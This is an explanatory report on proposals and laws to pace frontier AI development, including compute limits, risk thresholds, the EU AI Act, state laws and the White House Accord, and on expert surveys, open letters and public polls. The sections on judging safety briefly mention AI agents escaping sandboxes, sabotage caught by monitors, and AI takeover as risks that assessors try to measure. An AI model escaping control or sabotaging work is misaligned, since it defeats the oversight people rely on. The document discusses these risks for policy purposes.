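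In August the AI Futures Project thought the risk limit would be the best option if done well. By December it argued that the limit was not the right way to slow development for now. Lifland prefers caps on research compute to Amodei's plan to block models whose safety has not kept up. An auditor can measure how much compute a company uses for research, but cannot yet measure the chance that a model will take over.

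MIRI's draft international agreement, by Scher and colleagues, is the strictest of these proposals. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, restrict research that could get around the limit, and put large groups of AI chips under inspection. Frontier models now use about 10^27 calculations, a thousand times the limit. No company could earn an exemption with a good safety case, but people could keep using existing AI.

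### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest binding rules. Under its AI Act (2024), regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, impose fines, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is usually 3 percent of worldwide revenue. But the Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. In July the EU postponed its separate rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

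California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws penalize companies for breaking their published promises, but companies still write those promises themselves.

No comparable federal law exists. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

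Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation in Congress has largely stalled, but this could change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. They would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. Mowshowitz mentions that Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. These concern China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and would not require American companies to prove that their models are safe.

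*Страх от загуба на контрол* links to a headline about a lawsuit that seeks to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI. The plaintiffs face a difficult case because courts seldom halt a whole line of business over a disaster that has not happened.

| Rule | Trigger | What the developer must show | Who judges | If the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy until February 2026 | Capability threshold | Safeguards that match the threshold | Anthropic | It pauses |
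| Anthropic's policy now | Capability threshold | Safety plans and risk reports | Anthropic | No pause if it lacks a significant lead |
| OpenAI's framework | High or Critical level | Adequate safeguards | OpenAI | It holds the model back, but may relax the rule if a rival does |
| Amodei's waiting period | Much stronger model | Nothing, but 60 to 90 days must pass | An agency, which can extend the wait | The model cannot help build its successor |
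| Amodei's capability thresholds | Set level of capability | Matching safety and security | Government | Government can block training or deployment |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Perplexity and other tests | Monitorability, at the first threshold | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI Futures Project's risk limit | Continuing operation | Risk below a monthly maximum | Outside assessors | It must slow down or take other precautions |
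| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above 10^24 calculations | No exemption available | International inspectors | The run is illegal |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10^25 calculations | Assessment and reduction of risks | European Commission | Fines, restriction or withdrawal |
| California and New York | Frontier models from large developers | A published framework and incident reports | State officials | Fines |
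| White House Accord | Signature | Internal controls | Auditor and board committee | No legal penalty |

Of the rules now in force, only the EU's lets an outsider stop a model for safety reasons, and that power is weakest before release.

### Can anyone judge safety well enough?

Rules that make further capability depend on safety work only if someone can tell whether a model is safe. Aviation regulators can check a failure rate against millions of flights, but nobody has a similar record for AI takeover, and people might not recover from a single failure. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because so little is known about how to assess AI risk.

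A weak test also becomes weaker if a company can take it repeatedly. Suppose an assessor wrongly passes an unsafe model 10 percent of the time. If the company resubmits the model with only superficial changes, and each result is independent, the model has a 41 percent chance of passing within five attempts. The assessor could reduce this risk by requiring the company to explain each failure before it reapplies.

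Assessors cannot measure the chance of a takeover, but they can measure narrower things, such as how often a capable agent escapes from a sandbox or how much sabotage a monitor catches. A company that fails such tests is clearly not ready, although passing them does not prove that it is. Another option is to use rules that do not require measuring safety, such as waiting periods and compute limits. These are easier to enforce, but they delay companies whose models are safe.

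In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz says that OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak's plan for keeping people in control would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set one.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggest preparing before these questions are answered. They recommend policies that would make it possible to slow automated AI research if necessary but would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. For example, a government could train auditors now without yet restricting anyone.

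### Who should judge?

Companies know the most about their own models, but they also have the strongest interest in seeing them pass safety checks. Mowshowitz worries that a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law without revealing much. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California alongside its own scaling policy.

Amodei's main answer is embedded evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. They can examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting them.

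Mowshowitz says the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. In METR's report on Anthropic, the company redacted the analysis of what might slow its research down and some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Readers can see that METR is worried but cannot check all of its reasons. A law could require evaluators to give the full report to a regulator, which would protect trade secrets from competitors without letting the company decide who sees the evidence.

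Government regulators could also make mistakes or abuse their power. The AI Futures Project warns that a government could use vague risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that the assessor was biased. A rule that every company must use 70 percent of its compute to serve customers is harder to abuse. Amodei wants the government to follow a well-defined procedure before it blocks a model. Lifland accepts that giving the government this power has huge problems, but thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

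### Do the rules favour large companies?

When Anthropic asked in June for the option to slow AI development, it was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* suggests that any market leader would want its competitors to stop catching up, though it says Anthropic's leaders seem sincere.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, makes the more specific accusation that Anthropic is lobbying for a law that would cover models trained with 10^25 calculations, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. That threshold is the same as the EU's and a hundredth of what frontier models use. Sacks says a start-up that adapted a freely available model of that size would presumably have to follow all the rules, which a large company could afford much more easily.

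The safety argument for a low threshold is that algorithms keep getting more efficient, but this is a better reason to lower the threshold over time than to set it low today. If efficiency triples each year, developers will be able to match today's frontier models with a hundredth of the compute in a little over four years. If it grows tenfold a year, that will take two years. Lawmakers could also exempt small companies, as California does with the heaviest duties in SB 53, or put the duties on whoever trained the original model.

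Some of the proposals would burden the leaders more than their rivals. A required wait before using the strongest model for research doesn't affect a company that doesn't have one, and publishing safety research helps competitors. Rules that require expensive paperwork from everyone burden the rivals more. The objection is therefore a good reason to examine where a law sets its thresholds, but a weaker reason to reject every such law.

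### Would China believe it?

The Chinese government called Amodei's September proposal fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run *Global Times* as accusing the United States of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". China has some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wants to cooperate with it on safety while restricting the chips it can buy. Trump, by contrast, objects that a slowdown would let China catch up.

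China's distrust is a bigger problem for MIRI's agreement, which needs both countries, than for a domestic rule, which the United States can adopt alone and drop if its lead runs out. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow the American example, since it also has reason to fear losing control of AI. American companies that visibly held back their own models would be more convincing than companies that only asked others to slow down.

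Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much a domestic rule could achieve. Amodei thinks careful choices can make the risks very small, and mentions international agreements only briefly. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to negotiate during the pause. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

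## What experts and the public say about the pace of AI

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much to slow AI development, and so do AI researchers in general. Surveys can measure what people believe and want, and how much they disagree, but not whether fast development makes a misaligned AI more dangerous, because no respondent has seen the same technology arrive at two different speeds.

### What speed do researchers prefer?

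The longest series of surveys on this subject covers people who publish at leading AI conferences. In October 2023, 675 of them answered a question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) about "what rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". They had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

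That assumption removes a common objection to slowing down, that a rival would carry on, so someone who preferred slower progress in this survey might still oppose a slowdown by one company or country.

The fourth survey included the same question. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports its results, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from a Hungarian business news site, compares them with the earlier ones. The results came out in September 2026, but respondents had answered in December 2024.

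| Preferred speed | 2023 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 5 | 9 |
| Somewhat slower | 30 | about 25 |
| Current speed | 27 | 29 |
| Faster | 38 | 34 |

In both 2023 and 2024, researchers were split almost evenly between favoring slower and faster progress. Support for much slower progress nearly doubled, though from a low level. If about as many people answered in 2024 as in 2023, chance alone would rarely produce that rise, but it could plausibly explain the small fall in support for faster progress.

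Only 15 percent of the people invited took part in 2023, and 10 percent in 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. This is reassuring, but people with strong views about AI risk may still have been more likely to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may instead attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names.

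More recent evidence is weaker. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40 percent wanted to slow the most advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same survey, says that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. Support could therefore be reported as a minority or a majority, depending on whether the figure included people who wanted to stop. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

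### Expected speed and expected danger

How much someone wants to slow AI may depend on how fast they expect it to improve. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 299 researchers about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About 53 percent gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct.

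Forecasters were more doubtful about a smaller acceleration in the near future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, six years of AI progress would happen in two. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters, generalists with a strong forecasting record. This would triple the pace of progress, whereas METR estimated in November that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

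The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey that asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. These forecasts don't measure whether respondents want to delay the milestone.

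Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies, and the interviewees disagreed about what governments or companies should do.

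The worries they raised most often were that AI would concentrate power and that progress would accelerate out of public view. Either could be a reason to slow down even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, so people can agree that automated research is dangerous without agreeing about misaligned AI.

Estimates of the danger depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other respondents, asked for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, gave a median of 10 percent. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because it covers only one of the ways the outcome could happen.

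AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that four versions of the question all produced medians of 5 or 10 percent. The surveys are therefore fairly good evidence that a typical AI researcher takes the risk seriously, but they are too imprecise to distinguish 5 percent from 10. In the fourth survey, the median answer to the general question rose from 5 to 10 percent. The rise may be real, but it is no larger than the difference wording made in 2023.

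People can also take a risk seriously without considering it their main concern. Portfolio also describes a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

### Open letters

The number of people who sign an open letter doesn't show how common their view is, because the letter doesn't record who read it and decided not to sign. People who seek out a subject can also differ greatly from the wider profession. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was about 50 percent, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. The two surveys also differed in wording and date, but the paper describes self-selection as a likely cause of the gap.

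In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories. The statement sets no limit on AI below superintelligence, so a signatory might be content with the present pace of most AI development.

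When "Pacing the Frontier" launched in July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They warned that automated research could make AI improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political tools people would need to "deliberately pace the frontier". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also notes.

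Reports sometimes left out this distinction. A column in Deseret News (2026) described the letter as a request to slow development until people could be sure of controlling the models. By then the letter had 1,376 signatories, at least a quarter of them anonymous.

The signatories wanted different things. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI as saying that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Ball's colleague Leo Gao, who also signed, wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive.

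Mowshowitz reproduces a count from the first evening that uses staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate what share of each company's employees had signed the letter. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The other employees may have disagreed, not seen the letter or preferred to stay out of politics. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, which probably made signing easier there than at a company that opposed it.

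According to Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, some opponents said it would lead to international tyranny, and others dismissed it as a product of self-interest or delusion. The opponents might put their case better themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gives two stronger objections to slowing down: roughly 40 percent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and the United States could lose its lead to China if it slowed down alone. The second objection is much stronger against a unilateral slowdown than against the letter, which asks for an international effort. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post doubted that such an effort was realistic, because the US government does not want international bodies to make decisions about an important military technology.

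Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the letter as progress but criticised it for asking too little. He thought it should have said that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording but thought that many people would not have signed a letter containing the word "stop". The number of signatures a letter gets therefore depends partly on how much it commits people to.

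### What the public thinks

The best recent poll on the pace of AI comes from the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. The margin of error is 2.9 percentage points, and the pollsters recruited their panel by random sampling, which makes the result much stronger evidence than an open online survey. But OpenAI's September pause was in the news during the interviews, so some of the concern may have been temporary.

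Respondents may have said "too quickly" for many reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. One respondent, a truck driver, was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks, a concern that better tests for misalignment would not address.

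Other polls ask about related things and get quite different percentages.

| Poll of Americans | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Present speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AI Policy Institute | Regulating or slowing AI | 83% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute | US companies pacing development even if China does not agree | 65% in favour |
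| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | AI becoming too advanced for humans to control | 63% somewhat or very likely |

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports the two results from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. The 83 percent includes anyone who wants more regulation, even those who would like AI to develop faster, so it doesn't measure how many people want a slowdown. The 65 percent is more informative because the question mentioned a drawback, that China might keep going. Even so, "pace" is a mild word, and support might be lower if people were asked to accept a two-year delay in new medicines.

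The YouGov poll covered the danger of AI but not the pace of its development. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 percent of the poll's 1,770 respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. In the same poll, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. These answers are compatible, but they suggest that general fear of AI is a poor guide to what people would give up to slow it down.

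The public's 64 percent and the 34 percent of researchers who preferred slower progress are not directly comparable. The researchers answered 21 months earlier and came from many countries. They were also choosing the best future speed, while the public was judging the current speed.

There is better evidence that experts are more optimistic than the public about AI overall. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that 56 percent of AI experts and 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) also found experts more optimistic, but with lower figures for both groups. In its results, 33 percent of people who work with AI and 10 percent of the public held favourable views of AI's long-term impact. The two groups of experts differ by 23 points, so the choice of experts matters a lot.

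In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the public's median date for the eight-hour software tasks was seven years later than the experts'. So the public's view that AI is moving too fast does not seem to come from expecting more progress than experts do. People may instead feel that they or their government will need longer to adapt.

### Speed and safeguards

Few surveys ask separately about the speed of AI and the safeguards on it, but those by AI Impacts come close. The 2023 survey asked about the best rate of progress and also how much society should "prioritize AI safety research, relative to how much it is currently prioritized". Of the 1,329 researchers who answered the second question, 70 percent said more or much more, as did 72 percent in the fourth survey.

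Only about 35 percent preferred slower progress. If both groups of respondents were typical of the whole sample, at least 35 percent of researchers wanted more safety research but not slower progress, which is at least half of those who wanted more safety research. Many researchers therefore seem to think that safety work can improve without a slowdown, or that a slowdown would have too many drawbacks.

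However, someone could support safety research without wanting a safeguard such as a regulator blocking a dangerous model. The survey's definition of safety research included work on bias and on how to maximise the public benefits of AI.

In a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, more than 270 experts put the chance of a catastrophe in the next five years at 10 percent if nobody introduces further safeguards, according to NDTV. A catastrophe here means over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so it includes events far less serious than a permanent loss of control. The study appears to be *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whose 272 participants included only nine people from frontier AI companies. Without a matching estimate for a slower pace, the 10 percent figure can't show whether the experts think new safeguards or slowing down would help more.

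A better survey would ask each researcher to estimate the risk in four cases: AI progress at the present speed or half that speed, each with and without strong independent checks. One researcher might answer 10 percent for fast progress without checks, 8 percent for slow progress without checks, 3 percent for fast progress with checks and 2 percent for slow progress with checks. That researcher would think that slowing down and adding checks both help, but that checks matter much more. Another might answer 10, 4, 9 and 3 percent, in the same order, and have good reason to campaign for a slowdown first. Both could sign the same letter and tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast.
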